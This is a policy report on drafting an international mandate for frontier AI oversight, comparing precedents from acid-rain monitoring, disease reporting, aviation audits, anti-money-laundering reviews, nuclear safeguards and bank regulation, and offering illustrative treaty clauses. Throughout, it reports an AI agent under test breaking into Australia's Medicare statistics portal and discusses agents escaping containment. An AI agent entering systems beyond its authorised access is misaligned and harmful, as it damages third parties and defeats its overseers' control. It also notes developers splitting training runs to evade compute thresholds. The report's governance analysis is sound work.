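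A large training run, like a canal, is planned well in advance, so the developer could give notice. It is much harder to decide whom to notify. A canal in the Danube delta could affect neighboring Romania, but an AI agent with internet access could affect a hospital anywhere. The source state would have to notify either every other government or a central body acting for all of them, and it is unlikely to share a commercially secret plan with every government.

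### Measuring whose pollution lands where

Some harm crosses borders continuously, with no single event to report. In the 1960s and 1970s, acid rain was depleting fish in the lakes of Norway and Sweden, and scientists there suspected sulfur from British and continental power stations. The accused countries could reply that nobody had shown whose sulfur it was.

A European monitoring program known as EMEP, which began in 1977, supplied the missing evidence. It became part of the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which states on both sides of the Cold War signed in 1979. Its modeling centers were in Oslo and Moscow, so neither bloc had to rely on the other's calculations. In its modern form, the method has four steps:

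1. Each country reports its emissions, and EMEP places them on a map grid.
2. A computer model uses weather records to calculate where the pollution travels, how it changes chemically and where it comes down. Measuring stations provide a check on the results.
3. Researchers run the model again with one country's emissions reduced by 15 percent and everything else unchanged.
4. The difference between the two runs shows how much that country contributes to the pollution in each of the others.

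Suppose 100 units of sulfur fall on country B in the first run and 97 in the second, which cuts country A's emissions by 15 percent. The cut removed 3 units, so A contributes about 3 ÷ 0.15, or 20 units, a fifth of B's total. The scaling is approximate because pollutants react with one another. Repeating the calculation for every country produces a table of who pollutes whom. Norwegian authorities have used such estimates to attribute roughly 90 percent of Norway's acid rain to foreign sources.

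The first sulfur protocol, in 1985, hardly needed such a table. It required every party to cut its sulfur by 30 percent from the 1980 level, counting either its total emissions or only the part that crossed its borders. The second option is usually explained as a concession to the Soviet Union, which could meet it by cleaning up plants near its western border. This option is perhaps the purest example of a duty limited to cross-border harm, since a government could comply without improving the air its own people breathed.

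The 1994 protocol was more ambitious. Scientists estimated how much acid the soil and lakes in each area could absorb without lasting damage, and combined these estimates with EMEP's table and the cost of cuts in each country. Negotiators could then see which reductions would protect the most land for the least money, and they set a different target for each country. Britain, which had refused to join the 1985 protocol, agreed to cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2010. Attribution made these duties possible because a government could no longer deny its share of the pollution and could see what it would gain from its neighbors' cuts.

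Evidence alone was not enough to make states accept controls. Britain stayed out of the 1985 sulfur protocol although it was among the main sources of Norway's sulfur. West Germany dropped its opposition to controls in 1982, when its own forests seemed to be dying. Both cases fit the spillover argument that a state takes more care once it sees damage at home.

No one can currently build the same kind of table for AI. Sulfur comes out of known chimneys in fairly steady amounts, but AI incidents are irregular, attackers conceal which model they used, and developers have no record of how people use copies of models with public weights. A body could still collect incident reports in a common format and trace as many as possible to a developer. After some years it might be able to say which countries' laboratories repeatedly caused incidents abroad, though it would undercount incidents from laboratories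 that didn't look for them.

### The disease questions applied to an AI incident

The four questions in the health regulations need only small changes to work for AI. The table applies them to the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026.

| Question about an outbreak | Version for AI | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Has the system done serious harm, or could the same failure do so? | Arguable. The harm was minor, but a more critical target could have suffered badly |
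| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something new, or something nobody asked for? | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could the same system or failure affect other countries? | Yes, it already had |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Might other states restrict the system or its developer? | Unlikely while the incident was secret, more likely afterwards |

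Two clear yes answers are enough to require a report, so the United States would have had to report the break-in regardless of how serious anyone thought it was. The July attack on Hugging Face would also qualify on the first two questions alone, even though both companies were American. Drafters who worry that a cross-border mandate would miss such domestic warnings could adopt this rule.

The health deadlines would also have brought the warning forward. If American law had required OpenAI to tell the government once it had recorded the incident, by 12 August, and the government had taken the full 48 hours to assess the report and 24 to pass it on, Australia could have known by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. For OpenAI to notice the break-in sooner, a treaty would need its own version of Annex 1, requiring source states to make developers monitor their agents.

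The comparison with disease fails when a system is dangerous but has not yet caused harm. Suppose a developer finishes training a model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks unaided. Nobody has used it in an attack, so there is no outbreak to assess. The model is more like a dangerous virus in a laboratory freezer, which the health regulations don't require states to report. If the developer publishes the weights the next morning, a notice within 24 hours comes too late to stop the release.

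Drafters could try to treat the discovery itself as the event. The health regulations already define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a test result could be an occurrence of that kind. But the second question would then have the same flaw as Stauffacher's threshold, because only the first model with such an ability is unusual. Drafters would have to replace that question with a fixed level of capability.

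Even then, the report would depend on somebody having run the right test. Disease is eventually noticed because people become ill and go to hospitals, which their government can question. An AI capability may stay hidden until a developer tests for it, and a developer that would rather not report has a reason not to test. An outside body can find out whether the tests were run only if it is allowed to examine the source state's safeguards before anything goes wrong.

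## Mandates that examine a state's own safeguards

Governments already let outsiders examine how they supervise airlines, combat money laundering, account for plutonium and regulate their largest banks. These examinations cover domestic safeguards because harm abroad often begins with a domestic failure, such as an inspector not visiting a hangar or a bank not asking where a deposit came from. Governments' reasons for accepting examination differed by field, and some examinations have worked much better than others.

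### Aviation: auditing the regulator

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members. Under Article 33, a state must recognize another state's airworthiness certificates and pilot licenses if that state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. A passenger who boards a Thai aircraft in Tokyo therefore relies mostly on Thailand's regulator.

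For half a century ICAO had no regular way to find out whether states enforced the standards. It offered voluntary assessments in the mid-1990s, and its members made audits mandatory in 1998. The auditors examine the regulator rather than the airlines:

1. The government answers a questionnaire and supplies its laws, staffing records and inspection files.
2. A team visits the aviation authority. It may also go to an airline or an airport to see whether the authority's files match what happens there.
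3. The auditors work through several hundred questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The questions cover eight elements of a safety system, including legislation, qualified staff, licensing, inspections and the correction of known problems.
4. ICAO calculates the percentage of satisfactory answers, which it calls "effective implementation", and the government submits a plan to fix the rest.

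If 800 questions apply to a country and it passes 600, it scores 75 percent. Every question counts the same, so a missing manual lowers the score as much as a shortage of qualified inspectors. ICAO therefore has a separate warning, the "significant safety concern", for a state that creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or other operator continue without meeting the minimum requirements.

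Thailand received this warning in 2015, after auditors found serious faults in how its authority certified airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft or fine a government, but Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has rated foreign regulators since 1992, downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore the top rating until 2025.

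The audits carry weight because other states can refuse aircraft. An FAA downgrade stops a country's airlines from adding routes to the United States, and since 2006 the European Union has kept a list of banned airlines that sometimes includes every airline a country has certified. This power also helps explain why governments accepted the audits. Foreign regulators were going to judge them anyway, and many governments probably preferred a common ICAO test to a judgment by the United States alone.

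Refusal can work even against the strongest source state. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346, China grounded the model the next day. Europe and many other countries also grounded it before the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. But the audits had given no warning. The United States had scored well above the world average on them, even though the FAA was leaving much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An audit with hundreds of questions about laws and staffing reveals little about one bad judgment on a new technology, and an AI regulator would have to judge new technology constantly.

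The Chicago Convention does not apply to state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. Governments must still have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft. The exclusion depends on use, so an airliner counts as a state aircraft when the air force flies it. An aircraft normally does one job at a time, so this line is much easier to draw than the one between civilian and military AI.

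### Money laundering: judging results as well as laws

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from using banks. It has no treaty. Its members agree on forty Recommendations, and nine regional bodies extend these to more than 200 countries and territories. Officials from other countries, working with the FATF's secretariat, assess each country in two ways:

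- **Laws.** They rate the country on each Recommendation, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".
- **Results.** They visit, interview police, prosecutors and bankers, and rate eleven outcomes from "high" to "low". One outcome is whether the country actually convicts people for laundering money.

Countries often do much worse in practice than on paper. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the Recommendations into law. But 97 percent of those it had assessed received only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses were preventing money laundering. An AI body that only read statutes could similarly overrate a country that has a good safety law but nobody to apply it.

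A country with poor ratings usually gets a year to improve before the FATF considers putting it on its "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. The FATF attaches no sanctions to this list. Most of the damage comes from foreign banks, which treat customers from a listed country as riskier, ask them for more documents, and sometimes close their accounts. The FATF can ask governments to take countermeasures against countries on its "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea for years.

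Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average. The estimate is rough because listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, though Kida and Paetzold tried to account for this. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki looked at bank payment messages in 2016 and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before.

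The pressure does change what governments do. South Africa went on the grey list in February 2023 and came off in October 2025 after completing the 22 tasks it had been set. It is much harder to establish whether less dirty money moves around the world as a result. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize less than 1 percent of criminal money, which gives little reason to think that two decades of assessments had made laundering difficult.

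The FATF also has less influence over a country that others can't avoid dealing with. A bank that refused to deal with American customers, for example, would mostly hurt itself. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible ratings for preventing criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to name their real owners, and the FATF raised its rating of the country's legal rules in 2024. A year later the US Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from the requirement. The FATF never put the country on its grey list.

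#### From drug money to weapons

The FATF's subject has widened several times:

| Year | What the FATF added |
|---|---|
| 1990 | First Recommendations, aimed at drug money |
| 1996 | Money from other serious crimes |
| 2001 | The financing of terrorism |
| 2008 | Work on the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs |
| 2012 | A Recommendation on sanctions against such programs |
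| 2018 | Cryptocurrency and other virtual assets |

The largest expansion of the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) mandate was from money laundering to terrorist financing. Launderers hide where money came from, while people who finance terrorism may use clean money and hide where it is going. Despite this difference, FATF members agreed on eight new recommendations at a special meeting in Washington in October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and no parliament had to ratify the change.

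The mandate of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) widened in the way American officials now fear an AI body's would, although the United States was among the main supporters of that widening. Countries outside the FATF had the most reason to complain, because they had to follow rules on which they had no vote. Some governments also cited its recommendation on charities to restrict independent groups it had not meant to target, and the FATF revised the text in 2016 and 2023 to discourage this. An AI body that could add subjects this easily could respond quickly to a new danger, but a government could also use a rule about model misuse to justify watching its critics.

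The founding members accepted assessment because they wrote the standards and assessed one another. Others had less choice. In 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, all non-members and many of them small offshore centers.

### Nuclear energy: inspectors for weapons, peer review for safety

The IAEA can send inspectors to count a country's plutonium, but it has no general right to check whether the reactor that made it is safe.

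#### How safeguards work

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The safeguards' "exclusive purpose" under the treaty is to verify that states are not diverting nuclear energy to weapons. The standard agreement sets the technical goal of detecting the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in a timely way. For plutonium, a significant quantity is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need.

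The method resembles a warehouse audit. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, so it should have 105. If inspectors measure 104.2, the missing 0.8 could easily be measurement error. A gap of 9 kilograms would be alarming. But in a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of just 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and frequent visits.

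The agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so the IAEA doesn't have to prove what a government intended. If a state can't account for its material, whatever the reason, the IAEA's Board can report it to the UN Security Council. The same rule would be useful to an AI body, since a developer's intentions in an unexplained training run would be at least as hard to establish.

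#### What changed after Iraq

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main research center at Tuwaitha to check the material it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a secret program to enrich uranium, part of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The routine inspections had verified Iraq's declarations without testing whether they were complete.

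The IAEA already had the right to request "special inspections" elsewhere, but it hardly used it. When it asked North Korea for one in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more to work with:

- The state must declare more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges.
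- Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They may also visit certain other locations to resolve a question.
- They may wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of undeclared work.
- The state may arrange "managed access", for instance by covering equipment, to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs.

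The protocol is voluntary, although more than 140 states have brought it into force. The lesson of Iraq for AI is that an accurate report on one declared data center can't be used to tell what is happening in the data center next door. To detect secret training runs, a body would need information on chips and electricity as well as on the runs that developers declared.

#### Why safety stayed with the state

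Chernobyl led states to adopt a separate treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in 1994. It applies to civil nuclear power plants on land and leaves responsibility for safety with the state where the plant stands. Each party must have safety laws and a regulator effectively separate from the bodies promoting nuclear power. Every three years, each party submits a report, answers other parties' written questions and discusses the report at a closed meeting. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties.

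Japan went through several of these reviews while its regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Foreign experts on an IAEA mission in 2007 also advised Japan to clarify the regulator's role, but the convention gave outsiders no means of forcing a change. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima, and a commission of the Japanese parliament later blamed collusion among the government, the regulator and the operator. Japan then created an independent regulator. In 2015 the United States and others opposed a Swiss proposal for a binding duty to upgrade old reactors, and the parties settled for a declaration.

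Governments let inspectors swab the walls of nuclear facilities to check whether material has been diverted to weapons, but allow only polite questions about reactor safety. They accept the intrusive inspections largely because the purpose is narrow. An inspector who may look only for missing plutonium can't use the visit to criticize energy policy or close a profitable plant. Each state also holds back from building weapons only if it believes its rivals are doing the same, so it gains from inspections of others and accepts inspections of itself in return. A reactor accident, by contrast, usually does the most damage in the country where it happens, so governments could argue that the owner already had every reason to be careful.

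A frontier AI race between the United States and China resembles the nuclear weapons problem, while a badly contained AI test resembles a reactor accident. The nuclear precedent suggests that governments would accept deep inspection more readily to detect one defined act, such as a secret training run above a threshold, than to assess the general quality of their AI safety rules.

The treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their weapons and does not require them to accept safeguards, although they would be the most interesting countries to inspect. All five have volunteered some civilian sites. The United States first made its offer in 1967, to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Washington has thus opened some of its commercial plants to international inspectors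 before, with an exception for national security, because it wanted other countries to open theirs.

### Banking: rules for banks that operate across borders

In the 1980s, after Latin American countries stopped paying their debts, the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses. The banks objected that their Japanese rivals held less. The United States wanted foreign banks to face the same rules as its own, and in 1987 it agreed with Britain on a common standard, with the implied threat of applying it to foreign banks operating in the two countries. Japan and the other leading economies joined them in the first Basel accord a year later.

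The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, writes banking standards that its members promise to put into national law, but it can't enforce them. Its *Scope and definitions* limits the framework to "internationally active banks" and applies it to the whole banking group, partly so that a bank can't move risk to a lightly regulated subsidiary. Countries differ on which banks they include. The EU applies the standards to nearly all its banks, while the United States applies the full set only to the largest.

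The biggest banks face extra requirements. The Committee's reason is the spillover argument: because the failure of such a bank could damage many countries, the problem "requires a global minimum agreement". Supervisors identify these banks as follows:

1. They collect data from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks.
2. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the total for the sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 points.
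3. They combine the indicators into five categories, each worth 20 percent: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border activity. The overall score is the average of the five.
4. A bank normally goes on the list from 130 points. Each further 100 points moves it to a higher category, where it must hold more capital. Supervisors can override the result, but only in exceptional cases.

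Banco de España (2025) published the figures for Banco Santander, based on data from the end of 2024:

(173 + 148 + 51 + 150 + 493) ÷ 5 = 203

The score of 493 is for cross-border activity. If Santander had done all its business in Spain and its other scores had stayed the same, its total would have been 104, too low for the list. The total also depends on what counts as a border, and it is 194 under an alternative EU measure that treats the countries of the European banking union as one. The bank's newest total is 208, with the cross-border score still at 493, according to OKdiario's *Banco Santander gana más peso en la banca mundial* (2026).

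The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20, published its latest list of the world's most important banks on 25 November 2026. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the full list. Banks on the list need extra capital equal to a percentage of their risk-weighted assets, so a bank in the lowest category with €500 billion of such assets needs another €5 billion.

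| Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|
| 3.5% | None |
| 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Crédit Agricole, UBS |
| 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

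Thirteen of the 29 banks are American or Chinese. Gandel (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that membership has not changed since 2023. This year BNP Paribas moved up a category and MUFG moved down. Supervisors keep the top category empty to discourage banks from growing into it.

#### What the score leaves out

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. Supervisors adjusting a score may not consider how well the bank's home country regulates it. This was diplomatically clever, because a government can accept that its bank is very large without having to accept criticism of its regulator. The Committee separately checks whether members' rules match the standards. In 2014 it graded the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, but the EU kept several of the rules in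 question.

The Basel figures are minimums. The Federal Reserve sets the requirement for American banks by its own method, and Migliorato (2025) reported in *JP Morgan attracts bigger add-on from Fed's G-Sib scoring* that this method gave JPMorgan double the Basel surcharge. So a country that dislikes international control can still use an international standard as a minimum and set stricter requirements at home.

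For banks that matter mainly at home, the Committee sets only principles and lets national authorities score them, because those authorities know the local economy best. It still sets principles because such a bank's failure can hurt a neighboring country or a region, a kind of harm that the IMF's test largely excludes.

Banks respond to the scoring, though not always in the intended way. *Regulator takes action against big banks manipulating capital rules* (BusinessLIVE, 2024) describes a Basel Committee study which found that the listed banks' role had shrunk in every category. It also cites a 2021 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which found that up to 13 EU banks would have faced stricter treatment without "window dressing", the practice of shrinking the balance sheet shortly before supervisors measure it. AI developers could get around a computing threshold in a similar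 way, for example by splitting one large training run into two that each stay below it.

Two bank failures in March 2023 exposed other gaps. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small and too domestic for the list, and American rules had exempted it from a Basel liquidity standard. Its collapse still frightened depositors and investors in several countries, and the British government had to find a buyer for its London subsidiary over a weekend. Days later Credit Suisse, which was on the list and met its capital requirements, lost so many deposits that the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS. The extra capital may have reduced the losses to others, but it did not prevent the bank's failure.

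### The mandates compared

| | Purpose | How deep the review goes | Who faces examination | Consequences | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICAO audits** | Safe international flights | Laws, staff and inspections, with some visits to airlines | National regulators | Other states can refuse aircraft or restrict routes | Military, customs and police aircraft |
| **FATF assessments** | Stopping criminal, terrorist and weapons finance | Laws and measured results | Whole national systems, including police and courts | Listing, after which banks and investors pull back | No general exemption for small or domestic banks |
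| **IAEA safeguards** | Detecting diversion to weapons | Inspectors measure material on site | States without nuclear weapons, and some volunteered sites in the five with them | Report to the Security Council | Military material in the five weapon states; nonexplosive military uses by agreement |
| **Convention on Nuclear Safety** | Preventing accidents | National reports and questions from peers | States' oversight of their power plants | Embarrassment, mostly in private | Military reactors, research reactors and ships |
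| **Basel standards** | Stable international banking | Bank data, plus a check on national rules | Internationally active banks, through their own supervisors | More capital; a poor grade for a state that departs from the rules | Banks that operate only at home |

A more thorough review does not always lead to a harsher penalty. The IAEA sees more than any other body, but the consequences of its findings depend on the Security Council, where five states have a veto. The FATF's reviews are less thorough, yet being on its list can cost a country billions because private banks act on the list without waiting for a vote.

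A review can also be deep without giving foreigners access to companies. Under the ICAO and Basel systems, the national regulator does most of the inspecting and outsiders check the regulator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adopts this arrangement for AI, partly to reassure states with frontier laboratories that a monitoring body would not be used to steal their technology.

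### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Examining safeguards is more practical when there are few places to look, and frontier AI easily meets this condition. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each of the goods controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. This advantage will shrink if developers come to need less computing power for the same work.

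The American and Chinese governments have also accepted this type of review before. Both belong to the FATF and the Basel Committee, where other members, including each other, assess how they regulate their own banks. Neither government regards that as surrendering control of its financial system. But the two countries joined for reasons that don't yet apply to AI. American banks and airlines already faced binding rules at home, so international standards added little burden and restrained their competitors. An ICAO-style audit of American AI oversight would have few binding federal rules to assess. If Congress passed such rules, American developers would have a strong reason to want Chinese developers held to the same standard, much as American banks wanted Japanese banks to be in the 1980s.

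Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than American officials suggest, at least for a body that examines regulators. A. Q. Khan, who committed the most damaging known theft of enrichment technology when he took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, was an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, not an inspector. But in the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's special weapons inspections in Iraq, which were separate from the IAEA's, as cover for eavesdropping. Confidential IAEA reports to its Board also reach journalists within hours. And a thief can run stolen model weights the same day, without the years it takes to turn a stolen centrifuge design into a working plant.

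Frontier AI is harder to measure. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and regulators can add up a bank's foreign loans, but the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, which only roughly indicates what a model can do. A body could borrow the Basel method and score developers on the damage a failure would cause, based on the number of users abroad, the hospitals and banks that depend on the model, and how easily they could switch to another. This would avoid arguments about which laboratories are careless. But it would give a score close to zero to an experimental agent with no customers, such as OpenAI's agent when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

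The aviation and finance regimes get most of their force from refusal, which would work only partly for AI. A country can ban the sale of an uncertified model, just as it can turn away an aircraft, but a ban wouldn't stop an agent that has escaped from a test and is already inside a hospital's network. Refusing to sell chips or cloud services would hurt a developer more, but American companies design most of the leading chips and own much of the world's cloud capacity, so this threat has little force against the United States. The FATF's experience with anonymous American companies suggests that Washington might change a law after a bad report and then change it back.

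Military exclusions made all of these bargains easier to accept except, in part, the FATF's, which covers money rather than equipment. An AI body would probably need one too. An exclusion like aviation's would free a developer from review once the army adopted its model, even if millions of civilians also used it. Drafters could instead exempt particular military uses and still cover the training and testing of a model that also has civilian customers. The IAEA's standard agreement, a precedent of sorts, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as a submarine's reactor, but only for as long as that use lasts.

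The nuclear treaty also won broad support by exempting the five weapon states from its main restrictions. Drafters of an AI agreement can't do the same, because the states most likely to demand an exemption have the laboratories that inspectors would need to examine. Exempting the United States and China would remove most of those laboratories from inspection.

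## Options for writing a frontier AI mandate

Five options cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed for a frontier AI body. The draft clauses below are illustrations for comparing the options, and no government has proposed them. In each clause, "the Body" is the international institution and a "Party" is a state that has joined the agreement.

### Five draft clauses

#### Act only on incidents with effects abroad

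> *Illustration:* Each Party shall require its developers to notify it within 24 hours of learning that one of their AI systems has entered or disrupted a computer system in another State or caused other harm there. The Party shall warn that State and the Body within a further 48 hours. The Body may ask the Party for the facts needed to limit the harm and prevent a repeat.

The deadlines resemble those for disease outbreaks. Governments could probably agree on this clause soonest, because it requires very little of a state until one of its systems causes trouble. It would suit governments that want oversight to stay national but accept that other countries deserve a warning. Its main weakness is that the Body acts only after the damage is done. It also discourages developers from monitoring their agents, since a company that doesn't monitor them has nothing to report.

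#### Cover every system above a threshold

> *Illustration:* This Agreement applies to every AI system whose training uses more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its effects so far. The Party with jurisdiction over the developer shall declare the system to the Body before training passes that level. The Body may verify the declaration and may require tests for the dangers listed in the Annex before anyone, including the developer, uses the system.

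A clause based on a computing-power threshold could apply to a dangerous system before it hurts anyone. The same threshold would apply to American and Chinese laboratories, much as the Basel rules score banks on their size and connections without judging their managers. This option would most satisfy people who fear losing control of AI. Its main weakness is that computing power is a rough guide to danger and becomes less reliable over time.

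Negotiators would also disagree about where to set the threshold for training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set thresholds. Those four would ban training above levels that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. At the strict end, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring it above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The choice of threshold can therefore turn a reporting rule for a few companies into a ban on repeating the training of a model that is already public.

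#### Review domestic safeguards against cross-border risks only

> *Illustration:* Every two years, the Body shall review how each Party with a frontier developer prevents AI systems from causing significant harm in other States. The review shall cover the Party's laws, its regulator's staff and powers, and its inspections of developers. The Body shall not assess safeguards against harm that stays within the Party's territory. Within six months of the review, the Party shall publish a plan to correct any serious weakness.

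This review examines the regulator, as an aviation audit does, so inspectors can look for the causes of an accident in advance and seldom need to handle a model. It would satisfy people who want a narrow mandate but accept that cross-border harm has domestic causes. Belfield describes requirements that domestic law might place on a developer, and reviewers could use these as a checklist. The developer would have to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect the model from theft, report large data centers and share safety test results.

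The clause's main weakness is that a regulator with good laws and enough staff can still misjudge a new system, as the American aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX. The clause also gives the Body no power over the model itself.

#### Discuss all relevant policy, but attach duties to a narrow list

> *Illustration:* The Body may discuss with a Party any policy that significantly affects the risks frontier AI poses to other States, and may suggest alternatives, but may not require the Party to change the policy. Parties have binding duties only on the matters in the Annex: containing systems under test, reporting escapes within 72 hours and protecting model weights from theft.

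This clause follows the IMF's 2012 decision. Its main advantage is that the Body can raise a subsidy or a release policy without the drafters deciding in advance whether every such policy deserves a binding rule. It would suit affected states that want a place to question Washington and Beijing, and those two governments might tolerate it because it imposes few duties. It also fits the September call published by the President of the Republic of Finland for an institution that can convene states. Its main weakness, as with the IMF, is that a powerful state can discuss its policy every year and never change it.

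#### Cover domestic harm as well

A mandate could read, "The Body may review how each Party prevents AI systems from causing serious harm to people, in its own territory or abroad. The Party shall respond publicly to each of the Body's recommendations within six months and report its progress at the next review."

The Elders and many human rights groups would prefer this clause. It covers the harm people are most likely to experience, and it gives countries without a frontier laboratory a reason to care about the reviews. Its main weakness is that it spreads the staff thinly and gives the main source states an easy reason to stay out.

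### The same four cases under each clause

The table shows what the Body could ask, whom it would ask and what duty would follow. It covers only cases where every state involved has joined.

| Clause | An agent under test enters a foreign government's system | A developer publishes a capable model's weights | A large internal training run has shown no harm | A national benefits system discriminates |
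|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incidents** | Asks the source state for the cause and the logs. The state must warn the victim within three days | Asks nothing until someone abroad suffers harm | Asks nothing | Asks nothing |
| **Threshold** | If the model is large enough, asks the source state for its declaration and test results. The state must have the developer complete any missing tests | Above 10²⁶ operations, asks the source state for tests before release. Below that, asks nothing | Asks the source state for a declaration and, through it, the developer for chip records. The state must ensure testing before use | Asks nothing |
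| **Safeguards** | Asks the regulator why its rules allowed the test. The state must plan a correction | Asks the regulator whether anyone had to assess the release. If not, the state must plan a correction | Asks the regulator how it oversees such runs. The state must plan to close any serious gap | Asks nothing |
| **Wide discussion, few duties** | Asks the source state about the escape and any relevant policy. The state must report the escape and improve containment | Asks the source state about its release policy. The state must discuss it but need not change it | Asks the source state how it oversees the run. The state must see that the weights are secure | Asks nothing unless the same fault endangers other states |
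| **Domestic harm** | Asks the source state about its safeguards. The state must answer recommendations in public | Asks about release rules, with the same duty to answer | Asks how the state oversees the run, with the same duty to answer | Asks the welfare ministry for error rates and complaints. The government must answer recommendations in public |

The agent's break-in shows that the broadest clause isn't always the strongest. As drafted, the domestic harm clause sets no deadline for warning anyone, so the victim might not learn of the break-in until a review years later. An experimental agent may also run on a fairly small model, in which case the Body could ask nothing under the threshold clause, even though the agent had broken into a ministry.

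Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they can't be recalled, so a useful duty has to apply before release. The draft threshold clause would not have covered DeepSeek-R1, which took about a twenty-fifth of the computing power the threshold requires. The incident clause would help little, because a developer may never learn what people do with their copies. Federico Fusco's proposal, which Biometric Update describes, would fill part of this gap without a licensing system. A developer would confidentially notify a regulator, assess and reduce the risks, and limit access where a model with serious cyber capability could foreseeably expose others to harm. Drafters could add that duty to the short list in the wide-discussion clause.

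For the internal training run, only the threshold clause lets the Body examine the model itself. Reviewers under the safeguards clause could ask how the regulator learns of such runs, but they could get a satisfactory answer without learning whether this model was dangerous.

Something like the benefits case happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Its risk model used nationality as a factor, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Dutch journalists, members of parliament and the data protection authority exposed what had happened without an international AI body. Such a body would help most in countries where the press, parliament and regulators are weak, but the governments there may be the least willing to cooperate with it.

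### Who settles a dispute over scope

Suppose twenty countries run their benefits systems on one American model, and it wrongly flags the same kinds of claimant in all of them. The model has caused "other harm" abroad, so the incident clause arguably applies. The US government would reply that each ministry chose the software and could have tested it.

If the source state decides whether a case is in scope, it has a strong incentive to say that it isn't. If the Body's staff decide, the mandate may grow as the IMF's did. An outside panel would be more neutral but could be very slow; the inquiry into Ukraine's canal, for example, took two years. Drafters could make mistakes about scope less harmful by treating questions and duties differently, because an out-of-scope question wastes a few days of officials' time, whereas a mistaken duty could delay a model for months.

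> *Illustration:* A Party that believes a matter falls outside this Agreement may refer it to a panel of three experts, which shall decide within 30 days. Until the panel decides, the Party need not carry out any disputed duty, but it shall answer the Body's questions and ensure that the developer keeps the relevant records.

The duty to keep records matters because a developer may routinely delete test logs, and a panel that wins access after a month may find them gone.

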